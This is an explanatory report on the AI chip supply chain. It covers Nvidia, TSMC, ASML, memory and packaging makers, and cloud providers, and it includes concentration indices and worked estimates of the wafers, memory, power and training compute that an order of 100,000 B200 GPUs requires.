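# GPU supply chain bottlenecks: from chip design and TSMC to cloud providers

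## The companies between a chip design and a working data center

The GPU supply chain is the series of companies that turn a chip design into usable computing power. GPUs, or graphics processing units, started as chips for drawing images on a screen. AI researchers began training their systems on them around 2010 to 2012 because a GPU can do many simple calculations at once. Chips built for the arithmetic of AI models are called AI accelerators. GPUs are now the most common kind, and Google's TPUs are another.

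Nvidia designs the B200, a GPU for data centers, but has no factory to make it. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures the chip and depends on machines from the Netherlands to do so. The finished processor also needs memory, much of it from South Korean companies. Someone then has to build the chips into servers and find a building with enough electricity to run them. Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues (2021), writing for the Boston Consulting Group and the US chipmakers' trade association, found that no company or country covers the whole supply chain.

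### The stages in order

1. Design software comes from a few specialists, above all Synopsys and Cadence in the United States. Engineers use it to lay out and check a chip with billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating. Other specialists, such as Arm in Britain, license ready-made blocks of circuitry.
2. Chip designers decide what the chip should do and work out its circuits. Nvidia and AMD design accelerators to sell, while Google and Amazon design them mainly for their own data centers.
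3. Equipment makers supply the machines that fill a chip factory, more than 50 types of them. Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron are among the largest. ASML, the Dutch company, is the only maker of EUV lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light.
4. Fabrication is the printing of circuits onto wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold many copies of the same chip. TSMC leads at the advanced end, and Samsung and Intel compete with it.
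5. Memory makers produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor and feed it data. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in volume for these chips.
6. Packaging and testing companies cut the wafer into dies (a die is one chip cut from a wafer), mount them in protective packages and check that they work. For ordinary chips, contractors such as ASE and Amkor do this; the trade calls them OSATs, for outsourced semiconductor assembly and test. An AI accelerator needs advanced packaging, which joins processor dies and memory in one unit, and TSMC does most of that itself by a method it calls CoWoS.
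7. Server assemblers put the packaged accelerators onto boards, and the boards into racks with ordinary processors, network equipment and cooling. Foxconn and Quanta do this under contract, and Dell and Supermicro sell servers under their own names.
8. Data center operators supply the building, the power and the network. Many are cloud providers, which own the chips and rent out their use; the largest, known as hyperscalers, are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Stanford's AI Index counted 5,427 data centers in the United States in 2025, more than ten times as many as in any other country, the Taipei Times (2026) reported.
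9. The user, here an AI developer, trains and runs its models on chips that it has bought or that it rents over a network.

These stages overlap. ASML may have delivered the machine that prints a B200 years before anyone ordered that B200, and memory makers work in parallel with TSMC. Some companies also work at more than one stage. Samsung makes both processors and memory, and Google designs accelerators, fills data centers with them and rents them out. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, estimates that four designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM, by value, in 2025. Google and Amazon are also hyperscalers, so a developer that rents its chips may be renting from a company that competes with Nvidia for packaging and memory.

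### Wafers, dies and process nodes

A chip factory, or fab, starts with a blank wafer and builds up the circuits in layers. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project one layer of the pattern onto it, wash away the film where the light struck and etch the surface underneath. They then bombard the etched areas with charged atoms to change how those areas conduct electricity. The fab repeats this cycle hundreds of times with different chemicals, and connects the transistors with metal. Varas and colleagues count 400 to 1,400 steps. The average wafer takes about 12 weeks, and one on an advanced process can take 14 to 20, so even a fab with idle machines would need more than three months to finish the first advanced wafers in an order.

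A wafer yields hundreds of thousands of small, simple chips but only about a hundred large processors. Accelerators are large processors, so a big order uses up wafers quickly.

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, labeled in nanometers (billionths of a meter), such as 5nm, 3nm or 2nm. The number once referred to the size of a part of the transistor, but it no longer measures any physical feature. According to the OECD's *The chip landscape*, the old scheme of full and half steps between nodes lost its meaning below about 14 to 16nm, where progress came to depend on new transistor shapes and the labels came to depend partly on marketing. A smaller number still generally means more transistors in the same area, and so a more powerful chip.

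An AI chip's process node determines which machines a fab needs to make it. The OECD says a fab needs EUV machines to make chips at 5nm and below, while Varas and colleagues put the threshold at 7nm. The difference hardly affects accelerators, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* data set tracks their dies at TSMC's 3nm and 5nm classes, which fall under either threshold. Only ASML sells EUV machines. In 2021, one could cost $150 million and contained about 100,000 parts from more than 5,000 suppliers.

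### Why Nvidia does not make its own chips

In the 1960s, chip companies did everything themselves, from design to testing. Those that still do are called integrated device manufacturers, and the main examples here are Intel and the memory makers. Both design and manufacturing have since become much more expensive, design because it takes so many engineers and manufacturing because of the buildings and machines. By 2021, a new flagship smartphone processor could cost more than $1 billion to develop and take hundreds of people several years. Varas and colleagues estimated that a state-of-the-art fab for advanced logic (processors, as opposed to memory) cost about $20 billion, compared with $13 billion for a next-generation aircraft carrier.

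A fab that expensive has to run near full capacity, and few designers sell enough chips to keep one busy in both good and bad years. Foundries manufacture chips for many designers and spread the cost of the fab across them. TSMC, founded in 1987, was the first company to do only this. It doesn't sell its own chips, so designers can share their plans with it without helping a competitor. Samsung and Intel also manufacture chips for others, but they sell their own products too.

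Companies that design chips but own no fab, such as Nvidia, are called "fabless". According to Varas and colleagues, fabless companies spent 20 percent of their revenue on research and development and 4 percent on plant and equipment between 2016 and 2019, while foundries spent 9 percent and 34 percent. OSATs spent less than half the share of revenue that foundries did on plant and equipment, and had a gross margin of only 17 percent, compared with 50 percent for fabless companies. Fabless companies' share of all chip sales rose from under 10 percent in 2000 to almost 30 percent in 2019.

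Companies that design memory mostly still manufacture it themselves, because memory is a general-purpose product that one company can design once and sell in enormous volume. This is why SK Hynix both designs and manufactures its memory, while Nvidia designs the B200 and TSMC manufactures it.

The same costs that split the industry also reduced the number of companies in it, because a new entrant has to match the incumbents' spending at its stage. Varas and colleagues found that the top three companies in each activity generally took between 50 and 90 percent of its revenue.

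### Measuring the concentration

"A few companies" can mean one or seven, and the difference matters to a buyer and to a regulator. Economists measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the companies' market shares:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Each s is one company's market share, as a fraction. Squaring the shares gives large companies far more weight than small ones. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among ten companies scores 1,000. US antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, which is often easier to picture.

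Three companies hold the whole market for high-bandwidth memory, and the largest has about 57 percent. If the other two have 22 and 21 percent, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration is 10,000 × (0.57² + 0.22² + 0.21²), or 4,174. That is about as concentrated as a market of 2.4 equal-sized companies.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to AI's inputs, using values as of July 2026. The table below lists the stages of the chip chain that have a full score. Its last column shows the result of the simple division just described.

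| Stage | Leading share | HHI | Equal-sized companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top company) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV machines | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |

For other stages, Akimitsu gives only the share held by the leading company or companies. One company supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators. This is presumably Nvidia, since no other supplier is close to that size. That share alone would put the Herfindahl-Hirschman index at 7,396 or more. Five companies make 70 percent of all wafer-fabrication equipment, so that market is much less concentrated than the market for EUV machines, which is part of it. Akimitsu's table doesn't include server assembly.

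In Akimitsu's account, concentration rises from the user back toward the raw materials. Gallium, a metal used in chipmaking, is at the far end, with a score of 9,804 because China produces about 99 percent of it. The pattern is less regular within the chip chain. Design software comes first but scores only a little above the antitrust threshold, and the highest scores are in the middle, at the physical steps that only the most advanced chips require. Akimitsu is still right about remedies. A merger review cannot create a second ASML, so governments that care about these stages turn to export controls and subsidies.

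### How far to trust the figures

The cloud score is the least useful one for a buyer of AI computing power. It is based on revenue from all cloud infrastructure services, so it counts storing payroll records along with training a leading AI model. Akimitsu labels it a proxy for installed computing power, but the score leaves out the chips that AI developers own. A developer that wants to rent 100,000 B200s may well find fewer serious sellers than the seven equal-sized ones the score implies.

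The scores for memory, packaging and design software come from market analysts' estimates, which change from quarter to quarter. The packaging score of 8,100 is less exact than it looks, because it is the square of TSMC's estimated 90 percent share and Akimitsu leaves out the other tenth of the market. A single rival holding that whole tenth would raise the score to 8,200. If TSMC's real share were 80 percent, the score would drop to about 6,400, still more than three times the antitrust threshold. The estimates are good enough to rank the stages, but not to track small changes.

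Taiwan's often-repeated 92 percent share of leading-edge fabrication is a 2019 figure. Varas and colleagues give it as Taiwan's share of factory capacity below 10nm that year, with South Korea at 8 percent. Akimitsu lists the 92 percent among 2025 market figures but takes it from Khan's January 2021 report, *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024), from the same consultancy and trade association as the Varas study, gives 69 percent for Taiwan and 31 percent for South Korea in 2022. It forecasts 47 percent for Taiwan and 28 percent for the United States by 2032.

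A fall of 23 points in three years is suspiciously fast for an industry in which a new fab can take five years to bring into production. Some of the fall may come from how analysts sort factories into nodes. The 2024 study gives the United States no capacity below 10nm in 2022 because, according to Tom's Hardware, the analysts still counted Intel's improved 10nm process as 10nm after Intel renamed it "Intel 7". The Hoover Institution (2023), however, listed Intel with TSMC and Samsung as the only companies able to make logic chips below 10nm at commercial scale. The OECD sets its threshold for advanced logic at 20nm, and by that definition the United States had more than half as much capacity as Taiwan in September 2025.

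All of these shares are also based on where factories are located, and they include the processors in phones and laptops. The buyer of 100,000 B200s needs to know who can make AI accelerators, and their production is still almost as concentrated as before. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, according to the Stanford index reported by the Taipei Times.

### Who can see the order

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that chips are a practical place to govern AI because of this concentration and because governments can count and withhold physical goods. But having few suppliers helps a regulator only if those suppliers know enough to recognize the orders the regulator cares about. ASML sells machines that will each print many customers' chips for years. TSMC knows how many wafers Nvidia wants, but not necessarily who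 will end up with the GPUs. A cloud provider deals with the user directly, but by then the chips have been made and paid for. This leaves open the question of where in the supply chain someone outside the deal could see or stop a purchase of 100,000 B200s.

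## What a frontier-scale order requires in chips, wafers and memory

TSMC would measure an order for 100,000 B200s in wafers, memory makers in stacks and an electricity company in megawatts. A regulator that hopes to spot the order at one of these stages needs to know how large it would be there, and public figures are enough to work out most of these amounts.

Each chip in Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, contains two large processor dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. The order therefore requires 200,000 dies and 800,000 stacks. Nvidia sells the chips in servers of eight, or in racks that each hold 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs (NVIDIA, 2025). The order would fill 12,500 servers or about 1,390 racks.

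### From dies to wafers

A standard approximation gives the number of whole dies that fit on a round wafer:

dies per wafer ≈ πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter, 300 mm, and A is the area of one die. Epoch AI puts each B200 die at about 800 mm². The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area and gives 88. The second subtracts about 24 incomplete dies around the edge, which leaves roughly 65.

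Many of those 65 dies have defects. Epoch AI assumes that the yield, or the share of dies that work, is between 40 and 70 percent, and most likely 60 percent. At 60 percent, a wafer provides 39 good dies. Epoch AI's prices give nearly the same number. If a wafer costs $17,000 and two good dies cost about $900, each wafer must provide about 38.

Packaging then wastes some of the good dies. Epoch AI estimates that 65 to 95 percent of B200 packages pass their final test, and nobody can recover the dies or memory from a failed package. At 80 percent, the middle of that range, TSMC has to start 125,000 packages to finish 100,000. That takes 250,000 good dies, or about 6,400 wafers, and a million memory stacks.

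The packages also use a second kind of wafer. In the CoWoS process, TSMC mounts the dies and memory on a wafer-sized base and later cuts it into separate packages, so the industry measures packaging capacity in these wafers as well. Two dies cover 1,600 mm², and the eight memory stacks add 880 mm² if each covers about 110 mm². For a total of roughly 2,500 mm², the same formula gives 15 packages per wafer, though gaps between the parts could reduce that to about 12. At 15 per wafer, the order needs about 8,300 CoWoS wafers.

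| Item | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Good dies entering packaging | 250,000 | 211,000–308,000 |
| Memory stacks entering packaging | 1,000,000 | 842,000–1,231,000 |
| Processor wafers | 6,400 | 4,600–11,800 |
| CoWoS wafers | 8,300 | 7,000–12,800 |

One end of each range assumes that everything goes well, and the other that everything goes badly. Die yield has the largest effect on the number of processor wafers. Varying it alone moves the count from 5,500 to 9,600. Packaging yield moves the count only from 5,400 to 7,900, but also determines how much memory is wasted.

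These are small amounts for the suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC shipped 576,000 wafers from its 5nm family, which includes the B200's process, in the last quarter of 2025. The order would use about 1 percent of those wafers, or one day's output. The million memory stacks would cost about $360 million, roughly 3 percent of that quarter's HBM sales, and the order would take up about 4 percent of packaging capacity.

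### Price and power

The wafers are also a small part of the price. At $17,000 each, 6,400 wafers cost $109 million. According to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, memory is the largest cost in each chip, at $2,900. Packaging adds $1,100, and failed packages add about $1,000. Making the whole order would cost Nvidia around $640 million.

The sale price is much less certain because large buyers negotiate privately. gentic.news gives a reported range of $30,000 to $40,000 per chip, which would put the order at $3 billion to $4 billion, not counting the cost of a building.

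Nvidia might be able to fill a frontier-scale order without starting any new wafers. In January 2026 it had $8.8 billion of finished goods in stock, valued at production cost. Epoch AI assumes that GPUs account for 70 to 80 percent of Nvidia's inventory. At $6,400 each, that share of the finished goods would be about a million B200s. The actual stock was more mixed, since Reuters had reported that Nvidia was holding roughly 700,000 of its older H200s, probably for Chinese customers. Even so, if Nvidia fills a new order from stock, the foundry will have finished its work months earlier, and a regulator watching the foundry for signs of that order would be too late.

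A B200 draws up to 1,000 watts, and the server around it needs power for processors, fans and network equipment. NVIDIA (2026) rates an eight-GPU system at about 14.3 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per GPU. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* gives about 1.7 kilowatts per GPU with everything included. At those rates, the order would need 170 to 180 megawatts of electricity.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) raised the estimate for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, by 100,800 B300s (a later version of the B200), 197 megawatts and $7.5 billion. That increase is almost exactly the scale of this order, so the chips may be only about half of the total bill. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* puts 50,000 Blackwell GPUs in each Abilene building. The order would fill two buildings and draw about a quarter as much electricity as San Diego.

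### What the order can train

Training a model takes a very large number of multiplications and additions, and developers and regulators use the total to describe the size of a training run. The calculation is simple:

operations = chips × operations per second × utilization × seconds

Lenovo Press lists the B200 at 2.25 quadrillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. It also lists 4.5 quadrillion, but the chip reaches that speed only when half the numbers in a calculation are zero and it can skip them. NVIDIA's *HGX B200 PCF Summary* gives only the higher figure, as 36 quadrillion for eight chips, so readers can easily overstate the order's computing power by a factor of two.

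Utilization is the share of that top speed that a developer gets in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and 40 percent is a common assumption. Ninety days is also realistic. OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100s, according to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. With these values:

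100,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 7 × 10²⁶

A run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 14,300 B200s for 90 days. Those GPUs are a seventh of the order and account for about 200 racks, 26 megawatts of power and about 900 processor wafers. The whole order could finish the same run in 13 days.

| Assumption changed | Operations from the whole order | Chips needed for 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 × 10²⁶ | 14,300 |
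| 30% utilization | 5.2 × 10²⁶ | 19,100 |
| 50% utilization | 8.7 × 10²⁶ | 11,400 |
| Rack version of the chip | 7.8 × 10²⁶ | 12,900 |
| 8-bit numbers | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 7,100 |
| 30 days | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 42,900 |
| 180 days | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 7,100 |

The rack version is slightly faster because it can draw 1,200 watts. Lockwood lists it at 2.5 quadrillion operations per second, which hardly changes the result. The length of the run and the number format matter far more, and the developer chooses both. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a B200 handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and operations in the two formats count equally. A developer that is short of chips, or doesn't want to be seen buying many, can also train for longer.

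### Why companies buy more chips than a training run needs

Most of Anthropic's recent models would have needed even fewer than 14,300 B200s on these assumptions. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ operations. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) reported that many of them used far less. The group includes models that were ahead of everything else available. In early 2025, Anthropic had said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model but that future models would be much bigger (Willison, 2025). Better training methods seem to have produced much of the improvement that outsiders expected from more chips.

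backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the figure covers reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. Vladimir Nesov replied that the figure applies only to "most" Claude models, so the largest may have used more. Other companies may also need more computing power for the same result. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors.

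McCandlish also said that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss some highly capable models, and that Anthropic had been recommending 10²⁵ for large developers since June 2026. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs about 1,430 B200s for 90 days, and those GPUs would fit in 20 racks.

A company that orders 100,000 GPUs would use them for more than training the final model. Researchers run many experiments before and during that training, and answering users takes computing power once the model is released. In 2025, the publication Transformer cited an estimate that serving users took up 44 percent of OpenAI's computing power. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that tying up about half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months on one run "would be pretty irresponsible."

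The companies' total holdings are far larger. Analysts often convert different chips into equivalents of the H100, an earlier Nvidia GPU, and a B200 is worth about 2.3 of them at 16-bit precision. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and that Anthropic probably had at least a million. The 14,300 B200s would be about 3 percent of Anthropic's total. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You).

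The number of chips a company has limits how large a model it could train in a given time, but a regulator can infer little from it about what the company is actually training. An order for 100,000 chips could support one training run of 7 × 10²⁶ operations or seven smaller runs, or be used entirely to run a popular chatbot.

### The order beside the largest data centers

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put the Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, first at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 in Memphis at 946 and Abilene at 824. However, Epoch AI's description of the underlying data lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts, which would put it first. The chip order would need about a sixth or a seventh of the largest site's power, depending on which figure is used.

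The order is equivalent to about 227,000 H100s, which would have exceeded the record of 200,000 for a single site that stood until June 2025. Epoch AI dates the first site with 300,000 to that month. The record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a rule that defines a "large" cluster by a fixed number of chips will soon cover sites that are no longer exceptional.

A large site may also contain several separate clusters. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings with the same owner or operator as one data center, whether or not a network connects them. Training one model across all the buildings requires fast connections between their chips, which satellite photographs don't show.

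### The order in the units of export law

US export rules measure a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

A B200 performs 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 2,250 × 16, or 36,000. It is twice as fast at 8 bits and four times as fast at 4 bits, so its TPP is 36,000 in those formats too. Multiplying by the bit length prevents a seller from making a chip look more or less powerful by quoting its speed in a different format. The calculation excludes the doubling in speed from skipping zeros.

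The full order has a TPP of 3.6 billion, and the 14,300 chips have a TPP of about 515 million. To convert these speeds into a total amount of work, such as 10²⁶ operations, a regulator also has to know how long the chips will run, how busy they will be and which number format they will use. The seller can't be certain of any of this at the time of sale, which matters for rules that set their legal thresholds in TPP.

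The choice of number format matters more with Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Nesov puts Rubin's 8-bit speed at 4.4 times its 16-bit speed, so a developer that can train in 8-bit numbers would need less than a quarter as many Rubin chips as one that trains in 16-bit. With B200s, it would need half as many. Rubin's TPP is therefore 2.2 times as high at 8 bits as at 16, and the export rules use the highest value.

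## Fabrication: why almost every order goes through TSMC

The order for 100,000 B200s needs only about a day's output from TSMC's 5nm family. Nvidia can't take the design to another company's factory, and in late 2026 it can't easily get an extra day's output from TSMC either. At a ceremony in Arizona on December 4, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told customers, "I don't have any more wafers to share with you," according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*. Wei was joking, but a few minutes later AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, asked him for more in her own speech.

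### Machines that only ASML makes

The narrowest line that a lithography machine can print depends on the wavelength of its light and on its optics:

narrowest line ≈ k × wavelength / NA

NA is the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k depends on the fab's chemicals and methods, and 0.3 is a realistic value in production. The best machines of the previous generation use 193 nm light with an NA of 1.35, so they can print lines as narrow as about 43 nm. EUV machines use 13.5 nm light with an NA of 0.33, which lowers the limit to about 12 nm.

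A fab without EUV can still print finer features by splitting a layer's pattern across several exposures, as Chinese manufacturers do. But each extra exposure takes time and must align with the previous one to within a few nanometers, so costs rise and fewer chips work.

EUV light is hard to produce. To make it, the machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, turning each droplet into a hot gas that gives off the light. Air and glass both absorb EUV, so the machine has to keep the light in a vacuum and direct it with mirrors instead of lenses. ASML began working on the technology in the 1990s, and chipmakers didn't use it in volume until about 2019. Its Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, gave up. In 2012, Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought shares in ASML to help pay for development. A new competitor would need its own light source and mirrors as well as a machine,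 and only Zeiss in Germany makes mirrors that are precise enough.

ASML's output therefore limits how fast the whole industry can grow. It doesn't explain TSMC's lead over Samsung and Intel, which buy the same machines. TSMC doesn't plan to adopt ASML's newest machines, the "High-NA" version, until 2030, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026). These machines have an NA of 0.55 and can print lines about 7 nm wide. When an analyst pointed out that some competitors would have them sooner, Wei replied that TSMC would wait until the technology was mature and cheap enough for mass production.

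### Learning to make large dies

Yield is a better explanation. A simple model treats defects as if they fell on the wafer at random:

yield ≈ e^(−A × D)

A is again the area of the die, and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. Epoch AI's 60 percent yield for the B200 implies about 0.064 defects per square centimeter. A higher defect rate hurts a large die far more than a small one:

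| Defects per cm² | Yield, 100 mm² phone chip | Yield, 800 mm² B200 die | Processor wafers for the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% | 5,700 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% | 8,600 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% | 19,000 |
| 0.4 | 67% | 4% | 94,000 |

A foundry with 0.2 defects per square centimeter could run a decent business in phone chips, but four out of five of its B200 dies would be faulty. Although Nvidia can save some faulty dies by switching off the damaged parts, the foundry could still be a poor choice for accelerators.

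After buying the machines, a chipmaker still has to work out how to lower its defect rate. Its engineers have to trace each kind of failure to one of the many hundreds of manufacturing steps, change something, and then wait about three months for the next wafers to come out. The more wafers a fab runs, the more failures its engineers can study, so the company with the most customers learns fastest.

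TSMC has shown it can move this knowledge to a new site. It broke ground in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said defect density in Arizona was almost equal to Taiwan's.

### The cost of keeping up

TSMC spent $40.9 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025. It planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026, raised this to $60 billion to $64 billion in July, and kept that range in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Between 70 and 80 percent of the money goes to advanced processes. Each new node also requires more spending for the same number of wafers, and TSMC expects the next one to do so too. Analysts' forecasts for the company's 2027 spending average $75 billion, and UBS expects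 $90 billion.

Samsung's foundry business had $3.26 billion in sales in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, TSMC's capital spending for the year is nearly five times Samsung's foundry revenue. Samsung can also pay for fabs with its currently enormous memory profits, and Intel has the support of the US government. Wei argues that money doesn't shorten the work for either company. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he said it takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the capacity and reach high volume.

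### Moving a design to another foundry

Samsung couldn't make Nvidia's B200 from the existing design files, because they are specific to TSMC's manufacturing process. A foundry gives its customers a process design kit, a set of rules and measurements that describe how its transistors and wires behave. Nvidia's engineers laid out the B200's 208 billion transistors to fit TSMC's rules. They also used ready-made circuit blocks, such as memory cells and high-speed connections, and each version of these blocks is built for a single process.

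If Nvidia moved a chip from TSMC to another manufacturer, it could keep the logic (what the chip does) and the software that runs on it. It would have to redo the physical layout, replace the ready-made circuit blocks and check again that every signal arrives on time. It would then need a new set of masks, the plates that carry the circuit patterns, before it could make test chips and increase production.

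Wei has given two estimates of how long this takes. In January 2026 he said that a designer needs two or three years to make full use of an advanced technology and another one or two to ramp up production. In July he put the total at about five years. He has an interest in making the process sound slow, so the January range of three to five years is the safer estimate.

Some designers use more than one foundry. Nvidia had Samsung make its 2020 generation of gaming GPUs, then returned to TSMC for the next one. Tesla has both Samsung and TSMC making its AI5 chip. But these companies chose their foundries while they were designing the chip. A designer can switch foundries between generations, or pay for two layouts from the start, much more easily than it can move a chip already on sale.

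Neither Nvidia nor TSMC publishes what it would cost to move a chip design to another foundry. Developing a flagship phone processor can cost $1 billion, and a transferred design would reuse much of that kind of work, so several hundred million dollars is a reasonable guess. Nvidia could afford this on an order worth billions. The delay is a bigger problem than the cost. If Nvidia started in December 2026, it wouldn't have B200s from another foundry until sometime between late 2029 and late 2031, when few people would still want them.

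### TSMC's share of chips and of accelerators

TSMC earned a record 72.5 percent of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures reported in The Tribune (2026). Samsung was second with 5.9 percent, and the Chinese foundry SMIC was third with 5.4 percent. The five largest foundries alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, of about 5,350, which is slightly higher than that of a market split equally between two companies.

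This share covers all outsourced chipmaking, including cheap chips that manage power in household appliances, but leaves out the processors that Intel makes for itself. It is a share of revenue, and advanced wafers cost far more than older ones, so TSMC's share of the number of wafers must be smaller.

TSMC reports its sales by use, and high-performance computing made up 68 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026). This category is broader than AI, since it also includes network chips and processors for ordinary servers and PCs. In 2025, high-performance computing brought in 58 percent of TSMC's revenue, but AI accelerators accounted for only a "high-teens" percentage. The accelerator share has probably risen since then. In January, TSMC forecast that accelerator revenue would grow by more than 50 percent a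 year until 2029, and in July Wei said growth was "stronger" than that, without giving a figure.

Nobody seems to have measured TSMC's share of AI accelerator production. The most common figure, which Mint also gives, is that TSMC makes more than 90 percent of all leading-edge chips, a category that includes phone processors. Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading company eToro, says in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) that "Every leading AI chip still runs through its factories." Wei said in October that all AI customers work with TSMC (NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (2026)), though a customer can also work with Samsung.

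Nvidia probably supplies about 86 percent of accelerators, and TSMC makes its main data center GPUs, including every B200. TSMC also makes accelerators for AMD, Google and Amazon, so its share of all accelerators is at least about 86 percent and very likely above 90. Chinese foundries make most of the rest.

### How TSMC divides its wafers

TSMC allocates its capacity by planning with customers rather than by auction. Chip designers send it demand forecasts, and the two sides now start working together at least two to three years before production. Cloud providers, which eventually buy the chips, have also begun asking TSMC directly for capacity. TSMC then makes its own estimate of the market, decides how much to build and works out with its customers how to split the wafers among GPUs, ordinary processors and other accelerators.

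Wei doesn't believe the sum of his customers' forecasts. Every customer tries to tell him the truth, he said in July, but "all the truth together is not a truth." If ten companies each expect to win a fifth of the same market, together they will ask for twice as many chips as the market needs. So TSMC says it also checks data center buildings, their locations and the supply of racks to make sure its chips won't end up in storage.

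That means TSMC knows more about where chips are going than you'd expect from its place in the supply chain. But it sees only the total demand from each cloud provider, so it wouldn't necessarily know if a single cloud customer was putting together 100,000 GPUs. TSMC also collects this information to avoid building too much, not to screen anyone.

A forecast doesn't oblige a customer to buy anything, so suppliers in a shortage often want a stronger commitment, such as a binding purchase agreement or money in advance. During the chip shortage of 2021, Nvidia disclosed more than $3 billion of advance payments, made or promised, for future supply. Customers can also pay a premium for "hot lots", wafers that go to the front of the line at each machine. These arrive sooner, but everyone else's arrive later, and the fab doesn't make any more wafers in total.

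TSMC could also raise its prices until demand fell to match supply. Wei joked in July that he would like to charge four or five times as much, but said that customers wouldn't survive it. Nvidia would pay, because the two dies in a B200 cost about $900, and quadrupling that price would add $2,700 to a product that sells for at least $30,000. A maker of cheap phone chips might have to close. By keeping prices below what AI companies would pay, TSMC protects its other customers, but it also prolongs the shortage and has to decide who gets the wafers. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that people in the supply chain heard TSMC assert this bargaining power more openly in October.

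In early 2026 TSMC refused requests for more AI chips even from two of its largest customers, Nvidia and Broadcom (which helps Google produce its TPUs), according to a report by The Information summarized in Maruccia's *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom*. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, has since told a story about asking Wei, as a good friend, for more capacity. Wei replied that Apple, AMD and Nvidia were good friends too, and asked what he should tell them (聯合新聞網's *科技CEO三天王向台積要產能 凸顯AI訂單需求強勁*).

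Maruccia also reports that TSMC's most advanced lines could meet only a third of demand. Wei thinks the forecasts are too high in total, so the real gap is probably smaller.

It's still large, and Wei has described it similarly all year. In January he said cloud providers had told him that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck and that he should stop worrying about their electricity. At a shareholder meeting in June he said that growth was "insane" and that TSMC was "trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). He also said the shortage would last several years (Financial Express, *AI demand could outstrip chip supply for 'years', TSMC CEO warns*), and in July he expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030.

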